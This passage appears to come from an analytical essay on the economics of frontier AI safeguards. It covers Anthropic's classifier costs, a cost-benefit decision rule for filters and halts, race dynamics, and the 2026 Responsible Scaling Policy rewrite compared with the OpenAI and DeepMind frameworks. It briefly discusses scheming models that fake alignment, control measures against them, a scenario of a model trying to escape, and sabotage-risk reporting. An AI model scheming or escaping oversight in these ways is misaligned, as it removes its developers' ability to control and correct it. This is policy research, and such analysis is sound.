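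Both figures are upper bounds. The first assumes the classifiers ran on everything Anthropic sold, although in May only Opus 4 had them. The second assumes all of the growth depended on the new model, but customers could have used the older models more, and Anthropic would probably have recovered some of the lost growth after the release. The loss could exceed $62 million a month only if customers left for a rival and never came back.

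The delay also costs less in profit than in revenue, because Anthropic does not pay to run a model for customers it does not have. If inference takes half of revenue, the monthly loss falls to about $31 million. Classifiers with a 4% overhead would cost $5 million a month, about a sixth of that. With a 23.7% overhead, they would cost about $30 million a month, nearly as much as the delay. The comparison also depends on how long the company stays behind, because the classifiers use computing power for as long as the model is on sale, while the effect of a late release may fade within months.

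### When the classifiers became cheap

Four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, its published estimate of the classifiers' overhead was 23.7%, and Sharma and colleagues considered the system practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that this overhead and the system's refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Both judgments could be right if the classifiers were affordable on one expensive model but not on everything Anthropic sold.

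In May 2025, Anthropic put the classifiers only around its most expensive model and limited them to detecting content related to biological weapons. It also used smaller classifiers than the ones outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking, and warned that the smaller ones might be less robust. Anthropic interpreted its own standard as not requiring measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". The safeguards were therefore cheap partly because of decisions about how much protection to provide. Anthropic had also already paid for the research behind the classifiers, which involved more than 40 people, and could not have recovered that money by leaving them off.

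The classifiers for Opus 4 were probably cheap at adoption compared with a long delay, but they were not a trivial expense until the redesign of January 2026 made them nearly free. Anthropic extended ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was on sale by December 2025, without waiting for the redesign. Sonnet models are cheaper to run than Opus 4, so the same classifiers would have taken up a larger share of the running cost. This is modest evidence that Anthropic was willing to pay more than the minimum.

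Amodei wrote that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's profit margins, which suggests that the company did not pass the whole cost on to its customers. He also worried that competitors, which were not required to keep their classifiers, could save money by removing them. That saving might tempt a company in a price war if the overhead were 5%, but at 1% it would hardly be worth the bad publicity.

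## The argument that only cheap measures are taken

A company that filters its chatbot but never halts a training run may be weighing costs against benefits correctly, or it may care little about harm to other people. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### The decision rule

Suppose a developer suspects that its model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *L* the loss it would then cause despite the safeguards already in place. A further safeguard costs the developer *C* and removes a share *r* of that loss. The developer counts a share *s* of the loss as its own, where *s* is 1 if it minds harm to strangers as much as harm to itself and may be close to 0 if it considers only its own finances.

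The developer expects the safeguard to save it *p · r · s · L*, and acts if this is more than *C*. The lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile follows directly:

p > C / (r · s · L)

Suppose a danger would cause $100 billion of damage, and a developer treats all of that damage as its own loss. A filter that prevents half the damage costs $0.1 billion, roughly what Anthropic's classifiers may have cost in a year. The developer should use it if *p*, the probability of the damage, is above 0.1 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2%. Halting training would prevent the remaining $50 billion of damage but costs $5 billion, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5 / 50, or 10%.

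If ambiguous test results lead the developer to think the danger is 3% likely, it should switch on the filter and keep training. The filter costs $0.1 billion and prevents an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The halt would prevent another $1.5 billion in expected losses, but it would cost $5 billion.

Now suppose the developer counts only 1% of the harm. It will pay for the filter only if the probability of the danger is at least 20%. It will never halt, even if it is certain of the danger, because halting would cost $5 billion and avoid a loss it values at $0.5 billion. If the damage would instead be $10 trillion, a developer that counts all of it should halt even if the probability is only 0.1%.

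| Loss if the danger is real | Share the developer counts | Filter worthwhile above | Halt worthwhile above | Choice at a probability of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 0.2% | 10% | Filter only |
| $100 billion | 1% | 20% | Never | Neither |
| $10 trillion | 100% | 0.002% | 0.1% | Filter and halt |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 0.2% | 10% | Filter only |

A developer that counts all of a $100 billion loss makes the same choices as one that counts 1% of a $10 trillion loss, because the rule depends only on *s* multiplied by *L*. Both switch on the filter and keep training. This is proportionate for the first developer, but the second is declining to spend $5 billion on a halt that would spare the world an expected $150 billion in losses. A developer that adopts only cheap measures may therefore be responding in proportion to the risk or neglecting most of the loss.

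Under this rule, a working filter also makes a halt harder to justify. Without the filter, halting would remove the whole $100 billion loss and would be worthwhile above 5% instead of 10%. So a company that prepared its safeguards in advance has a legitimate reason to continue despite evidence that might otherwise have led it to halt.

But nobody knows the probability *p* or the loss *L* for a danger that has never occurred. A company can justify any measure, however unlikely the danger, by assuming a large enough loss, or dismiss all but the cheapest measures by assuming a small one. The rule can show what a company's choices imply about its beliefs, but it is much less useful for deciding what the company should do.

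### Why developers may discount harm, or only seem to

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If its model causes damage far greater than that, it goes bankrupt and other people bear the rest, so *s* shrinks as the disaster grows. Competition adds to the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs that gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In its illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months. A rule limiting how much all three may devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. The figures depend on the paper's assumptions, but the gap arises even though every lab would share in the harm from a catastrophe.

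Competition can also make a company look neglectful when it is not. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's halt removes little of the danger. If the halt in the example removed only a tenth of the remaining loss, the probability required to justify it would rise from 10% to 100%, even though the company still counted every dollar of harm. Investment theory normally advises firms to wait when a mistake would be very costly, on the assumption that a firm that waits escapes the mistake. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that assumption fails for a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, because the winner and the losers of the race would suffer alike.

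Two economic models support this explanation. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competing firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, even when the same firms would have chosen a date that suited society if they were maximizing their joint profit. They also find that firms may release too late because each waits to learn from the others' releases. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms race toward AGI once the market is large enough, even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off, so their executives could sincerely dislike the gamble and still take it.

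How much a company gives up by halting also depends on its competitive position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, since it offered a chance to catch up. The players risked far less than an AI company does, but the result suggests that a halt by a leading company is weaker evidence of unusual caution than the same halt by a company struggling to keep up.

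### Evidence that would separate proportion from neglect

Outsiders learn more about a developer when it refuses a cheap safeguard than when it adopts one. In the $100 billion example, a developer that thinks the danger is 3% likely should adopt the filter if it counts more than about 7% of the harm. If it leaves the filter off, it either counts very little of the harm or privately thinks the danger is less likely. If it adopts the filter, it may count 10% of the harm or all of it. Adoption is even weaker evidence that the developer counts the harm if the filter has other benefits, such as attracting staff and customers who value caution.

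A company that responds proportionately to risk should accept larger costs as evidence of danger accumulates, and at some point it should halt development. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that gives way to colleagues who worry about safety, but only up to a certain cost. Within that limit, it picks the measures that reduce risk most for the money. Such a developer may spend its safety budget very well and still spend no more when the probability of danger is 30% than when it is 3%. Outsiders could recognize it if its safety spending stayed level as the warnings got worse.

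Comparing measures that cost the same but protect different people is also useful. Securing model weights against theft also benefits the company, so spending as much on a safeguard that benefits only outsiders would be better evidence of how much the company values them. If a company refuses to halt development alone but readily halts when its rivals are bound to do the same, competitive pressure explains its earlier refusal better than indifference does.

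Companies could make it easier to judge whether they adopt only cheap safeguards by publishing, before a model is finished, how likely and how severe they think a danger is and how much they would pay to avoid it. Outsiders could then check the company's decision against its estimate. Without such a statement, a company can lower its estimate of the danger after learning what a safeguard costs, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the evidence or the cost.

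Changes to a company's own rules, such as Anthropic's rewritten footnote on insiders, raise the same suspicion. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, complained that Anthropic made that change quietly. In a related exchange, a critic claimed that companies revise their frameworks to avoid ever triggering measures they do not want. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, mostly agreed that Anthropic's framework was toothless, but said that the company's employees did not regard it as public relations and that Dario Amodei probably did not either. Both views can be right, because people who sincerely believe in a policy may still find good reasons to change it whenever it becomes burdensome.

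### The case that companies will accept only cheap safeguards

Some AI safety researchers expect companies to refuse expensive safeguards even when the danger is extreme. Their argument concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, auditable by outsiders, that a system is safe in its intended use. A high-assurance safety case for very advanced AI might have to show that the total risk of a catastrophe that kills or permanently disempowers humanity is below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. One researcher gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything a person can do remotely.

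Security is one obstacle. To meet the standard, a company would probably have to protect its model weights against the most capable states, even when those states try their hardest to get them. The researcher doubts that any company could do this within four years, especially without severely reducing its own productivity.

A scheming model pretends to share its makers' aims while pursuing its own, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe. The researcher sees about a 15% chance that the evidence will be favorable enough to lower the probability of scheming to 3%, which would still be twelve times the limit. A company could try to close the gap with controls that stop even a scheming model from doing damage, but the researcher sees perhaps a 40% chance that controls strong enough to reduce the risk tenfold would cost more than a competitive company could afford.

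Earlier AI systems could speed up safety research, adding the equivalent of about six years of work on an optimistic estimate. But five of those years would come from AI that makes research ten times faster, and such systems might themselves need high-assurance safety cases.

The company would therefore have to pause for many years, and by then it would no longer be a leading developer. The researcher expects companies to accept short delays and spend a small or moderate share of their resources on safety. A company's leaders would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe. Some might stop if they put the risk above 50%, but reaching that estimate would take something like catching a model trying to escape and having no plausible way to fix it.

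Under the decision rule, continuing at a risk of 5% a year looks like neglect. A pause of many years could cost a leading company hundreds of billions of dollars, but the end of humanity would be a vastly greater loss. Continuing is proportionate only if one company's pause would hardly reduce the danger, which the researcher believes is true in many cases. A company that is more careful than its rivals can use its advanced models to reduce the risk the others create, and pausing would give up that chance. But leaders of careless companies will probably think of themselves as the careful ones and reach the same conclusion.

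One respondent who accepts this argument asks why safety researchers still devote so much attention to expensive measures. Employees of AI companies have a reason not to say how little delay their employer would tolerate, because saying so would make the company sound reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies worry that discussing cheap measures will make it acceptable for companies to do no more. They may also hope that a company that refuses a large demand will then grant a smaller one.

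If the reply is right, researchers should prepare for much less favourable conditions. In one scenario, about ten safety-minded people work inside a company that is otherwise in a hurry. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and little political influence, so they can introduce only cheap measures that barely inconvenience their colleagues. If they went further, the company would find it easier to get rid of them than to let them carry on.

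Other people expect more of the companies. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic could not make a model safe, it should pause and put all its effort into safety and security. But this was his view of what Anthropic should do, and the company's framework at the time contained no clear promise to produce a high-assurance safety case. A company that wanted people to believe it would pause could publish the exact conditions for pausing and ask its employees to enforce them.

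Another objection is that the argument assumes companies act voluntarily. If governments required every company to show, in a "safety case", that its risks were acceptable, all of them would have a reason to pay for safety research, and none would fall behind by complying. Other dangerous industries are already regulated this way. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about whether safety cases would make frontier AI much safer. Skeptics expect them to have little effect on less responsible companies and worry that they would give false reassurance.

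The objection is sound, but it concerns what companies would do under different laws. The original argument is plausible as a forecast of what they will do voluntarily, though its probabilities are one person's guesses about AI that does not yet exist. It is also compatible with companies halting for a few weeks, which costs far more than a filter and far less than a pause of many years.

### How strong warnings can fail

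Stronger evidence may not settle the matter, even though every measure becomes worthwhile at some probability if the company counts enough of the harm. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives reasons for this doubt. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system, such as a set of tests whose results the rival cannot see. Each lab then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

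The labs can fall into what the author calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on current conditions. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it waits for a higher level of risk before acting than it otherwise would. As a result, both labs may continue despite a warning that ought to make them stop.

Suppose that in the worked example the halt costs a lab $5 billion if its rival keeps training but only $2 billion if the rival has also halted, and that it prevents the same $50 billion of loss in either case. A lab will then halt alone only if the danger is more than 10% likely, but will join a rival's halt if the danger is more than 4% likely. If both labs learn that the danger is 8% likely, the trap is that their response depends on what they were already doing. They will keep training if both were training, and stay halted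 if both had halted.

A lab has reason to distrust a rival's warning that would slow it down, which makes it harder for labs to coordinate by talking to each other. Suppose a lab thinks the danger is 1% likely, and its rival reports an alarm. If the rival's tests give an alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, the report should raise the lab's estimate to about 8%, enough for a joint halt. But if the lab suspects the rival of exaggerating, and so expects to hear an alarm 60% of the time even when there is no danger, the same report raises its estimate to only 1.5%, and the lab keeps training.

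A lab that shares only its most alarming results to make its warning more effective therefore gives its rival a reason to discount everything it shares. The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This means the rival needs adequate tests of its own, and a lab far ahead of everyone else may struggle to convince anyone of a danger that only its own model could reveal.

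Other theoretical work supports a similar conclusion. The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarizes a study by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which a joint slowdown depends on how much firms can see of each other's progress and whether each can regard the other as trustworthy and rational. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, which complicates any plan to pause together.

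These models assume that labs care about the danger and can calculate. Actual warnings may be harder to act on. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions that an alarming event must meet to produce an effective response, including that it happens at all and early enough for people to react. The paper considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that it is quite plausible that no event will meet all the conditions.

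A developer's inaction after a strong warning does not prove indifference. A lab that takes all the harm into account may still keep training because it expects its rival to do so. A halt by one lab while its rivals continue is better evidence of caution than a joint halt, because a lab gives up more by halting alone.

### Rio, Montreal and Kyoto

Environmental law has dealt with the same problem for decades. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it forbids governments to cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

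Economists call a measure cost-effective if it achieves a given goal at the lowest cost, so if only a halt can prevent a danger, the halt is cost-effective however much it costs. In ordinary speech, "cost-effective" means worth the cost, and on that reading Principle 15 comes close to the decision rule. Neither meaning is the same as "cheap". A developer that adopts a filter under uncertainty can claim the support of the Rio Declaration if it has compared the filter with a halt and found the halt too expensive for the danger, but not if it refuses to consider a halt at all.

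The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used costs and benefits to explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol struggled. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and rich countries agreed in Kyoto in 1997 to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Both treaties dealt with global dangers that would mostly harm future generations. Countries have almost eliminated the ozone-destroying chemicals, but Kyoto did little to reduce emissions, and the United States never ratified it.

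Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) attributes much of the difference in how the United States treated the Montreal and Kyoto protocols to what the country stood to gain. An official American estimate from the 1980s put the country's costs under Montreal at about $21 billion and its benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer, at more than $3.5 trillion. Its estimated benefits were over $1.3 trillion even if it acted alone. American chemical companies also expected to profit from selling substitutes. For Kyoto, an influential estimate put American costs at $325 billion and benefits at $12 billion.

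The United States did not need to care about foreigners or be certain of the science to support the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. A government that counted only its own citizens' gains took precautions because they were cheap relative to the harm they prevented, and the world benefited. By the same reasoning, its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol could reflect neglect of people in other countries, a low estimate of the damage from warming, or a treaty that achieved too little for its price.

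The history of the ozone treaty suggests that making AI safeguards cheaper may work better than persuading companies to accept expensive ones. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and Anthropic similarly redesigned its classifiers so that filtering cost almost nothing. But no comparable invention has made it cheap to halt a training run. If halting is the only way to deal with a danger, developers are in a position closer to that of countries asked to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol.

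### The dispute over evidence

Governments face a similar decision when they consider regulating AI, and the debate has centered on how much evidence to require. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which addressed the safety of advanced AI, and insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, took the more limited position that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal policy".

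That position is compatible with the decision rule, under which a more expensive measure requires a more probable danger. But a standard based only on a policy's cost leaves out the size of the loss. In the worked example, raising the loss from $100 billion to $10 trillion lowers the probability required for a halt from 10% to 0.1%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations. They argue that there is no past data from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AGI, so the estimate is not meaningful. If they are right, the rule cannot justify either halting or carrying on, since both choices depend on how likely the danger is.

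*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence can prevent people from ever obtaining it. Companies disclose their failures selectively. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and a technology can work well for years before it fails disastrously. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* adds that researchers mostly test AI on standardized laboratory benchmarks, which cannot reproduce everything a model will encounter in use.

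Casper and his co-authors also compare today's calls for evidence with those of industries that wanted to avoid regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic steps. The comparison shows how industries can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is mistaken for AI. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas when Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody had recorded a mass-casualty attack made possible by an AI model. A more specific complaint is that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to technology companies that their article did not disclose.

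The most useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their models, such as releasing them, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which usually costs much less and produces the missing evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen process measures they propose, and the United States had fully adopted one.

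Critics might object that the paperwork is a burden, but Casper and his co-authors reply that large developers have already promised to take many of these steps. Critics might also object that the information it produces will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that policy is working as it should if new evidence persuades lawmakers to go further.

Their proposal is in effect a cheap measure that makes it possible to judge the expensive ones. It also addresses a weakness of the decision rule, which takes the probability of danger as given even though developers do most of the testing. Companies have a reason not to investigate dangers too closely. Lawyers commonly advise them not to describe dangers in writing because an opponent could use the documents in court, as happened to Ford in a 1981 case about the Pinto's fuel tank. A developer that tests less, or records less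 of what it finds, can keep its estimate of the danger below the level that would require it to act.

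## February 2026: promises to pause become conditional

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic added conditions to its promise to pause. Its framework had required it to stop training or selling a model whose risks it could not reduce to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises a delay only if the company is well ahead of its competitors or if all of them are demonstrably careful. No model had yet forced Anthropic to pause, so the change mainly shows what the company thought it would lose by pausing.

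### The promise before and after

In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". But in a footnote, it said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

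Anthropic had already broadened this exception in the version that followed its 2023 framework. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the 2023 framework let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It will keep its ASL-3 protections in any case. At higher thresholds, the old framework would have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights. That level of security is now a recommendation to the industry.

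The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, but cannot yet match them itself.

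Neither promise covers a dangerous model when a careless rival is close behind, the case most likely to tempt a company to continue. They also don't cover a model that could help experts create a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI research that much. For that model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, but does not promise a delay.

The new framework also shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to act if it was in doubt about its own model, but now it doesn't have to delay if it is in doubt about its rivals. It concedes that it will often "not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in.

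Anthropic still promises to halt when it has a long lead. Halting would set it back least then, because a company that far ahead can stop for a while and still be first. A halt also does the most good in that situation, because no rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. A developer could therefore have written this clause either because it counted all of the harm or because it mainly wanted to avoid the expense of halting.

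Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Anthropic also introduced two regular publications. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering all the models it has released and any internal model that poses significant additional risks. The report must estimate the danger that remains with the safeguards in place and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

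If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, and it considers the risk across the industry high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where this reasoning plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic can therefore go ahead with a public explanation in some cases where the old framework required it to stop.

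The explanation is of some help in judging the company, but Anthropic itself estimates the danger and does not have to state how much it would give up to remove that danger. An outside review is mandatory only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund describe this as Anthropic "grading its own homework". In late April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews.

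The other publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend). For example, Anthropic planned to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress.

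By April 2 Anthropic had reported meeting two of the goals. It had launched its research projects on unusually strong security and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither shows that its models were better protected, but Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and published a personal account of it, expects the Roadmap to work because missing its goals would lead to embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews. He admits these are weaker incentives than the threat of having to stop training, but thinks realistic goals will motivate people more than unattainable ones. The Roadmap and Risk Reports take staff time, and a bad Risk Report could hurt sales, but they cost far less than a pause.

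### Competition, security and cost

Anthropic's main justification was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky wrote that some companies close behind the leaders, which he did not name, would treat a pause as an opportunity. The argument therefore rests on a plausible but untested prediction about rivals.

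The old footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if rivals were careless, so competition alone doesn't explain the rewrite. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the exception, but he leaned against waiting because employees would have had to work under two incompatible plans, one built on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low. He also feared that using the exception at the last moment would teach other companies to drop their promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

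To support its claim that the required security was out of reach, Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute. RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from government security agencies. But in its own recommendations to the industry, Anthropic asks for roughly Security Level 4, one level lower, so the example overstates the obstacle. Anthropic had, however, warned in its old framework that the top threshold for AI research might require more than the next security standard.

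According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross the thresholds that required protection against states. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that progress would slow just as much. But the old framework prescribed a pause until the safeguards were ready, so the protection was impossible to build in time only if the company intended to keep up with its rivals.

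The obstacle was therefore how much a company would lose to competitors by waiting. Karnofsky grants that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry did the same, but he does not believe that any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He also says that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", partly because employees will resist measures they find unreasonable. He comes close to conceding that companies adopt only cheap safeguards, at least where the alternative is a unilateral pause.

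His reasoning also depends on a pause by one company achieving little. The decision rule allows for that, but a company that would never accept a long delay could give the same explanation.

### The problem of ambiguous evidence

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, the evidence was inconclusive, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

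Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and says it did so "at reasonable costs". It treated ambiguity as a reason not to pause, however. Karnofsky expected a company that paused on such evidence to look alarmist, and thought the pause would encourage its rivals and help them raise money. Requiring stronger evidence for a more burdensome measure is consistent with the decision rule. But if the evidence remains ambiguous for years, as Karnofsky expects, a company that waits for convincing proof may never pause, even if the danger is real.

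Karnofsky also thought the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but his account supports the suspicion that the state of a company's safeguards can influence how it interprets its test results.

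On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic had ASL-3 security, which it already did, and argued that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own aims to an acceptable level. Anthropic had voluntarily prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same issues.

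Version 3.0 dropped this threshold and kept only one much like the higher threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic no longer promises to make the argument that the lower threshold required, though its Risk Reports may contain parts of it. If the old rule encouraged Anthropic to understate what its models could do, weakening the rule may make its assessments more honest, but it also means that Anthropic need not halt if it finds danger.

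### The reaction

News organizations presented the change as a concession to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, and cited an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This describes Anthropic's position fairly, although the exception in the footnote meant the trigger had never been quite binary.

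CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) noted that, the same week the rewrite was published, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that a $200 million defense contract was at risk, but also that an unnamed source had called the timing unrelated. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so the dispute is unlikely to have caused it, though it might have affected the publication date.

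Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, rejected the idea that Anthropic had been especially safe. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" and has long neglected the harm its products can already do. "Veneer" describes the promise to pause better than the company's safeguards as a whole, since Anthropic had built the ASL-3 protections and kept them.

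Other critics disagreed about how much had been lost. One commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's new policy argued that the old one had never made clear when the company would pause, because that depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the rewrite as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. Its writer wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the old policy, since a company that stopped because of a promise it regretted would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back.

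Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite and later became more favorable. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company would break. But they note that the old promise made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and they warn that a Risk Report admitting the danger will not provoke the same reaction as a pause. Other companies may also cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own promises without publishing more in return.

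They also ask why Anthropic did not make more unconditional promises that would place little burden on it, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or requiring the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Competition cannot explain why a company would refuse such a small burden. Karnofsky attributes the refusal to a general distrust of binding commitments, which he thinks often turn out to be mistaken and take effort away from more useful work. That could justify leaving out a staffing minimum, but it is a less convincing objection to a board vote.

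### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has made its safeguards depend on other developers. A clause it added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets it lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

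Google DeepMind's wording gives the company more freedom. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

| Framework | How rivals affect the requirements | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures | No specific test of what rivals are doing |
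| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead or all relevant rivals are demonstrably careful | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |

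Like OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's old footnote allowed exceptions to strict requirements. Anthropic's new policy is closer to Google's, but much more specific about when Anthropic will delay. As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the four because it applies only if a rival has already released a dangerous system and OpenAI remains the safer of the two, though OpenAI itself decides whether those conditions are met.

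OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change to this clause since August 2026. That month it proposed stricter requirements for California's AI safety law. If all developers had to meet them, a company would have less reason to lower its safeguards because of a careless rival. But the requirements could also favor OpenAI. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that a large company may already have the resources to absorb the costs, while its competitors may not.

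### The GPT-5.3-Codex rating

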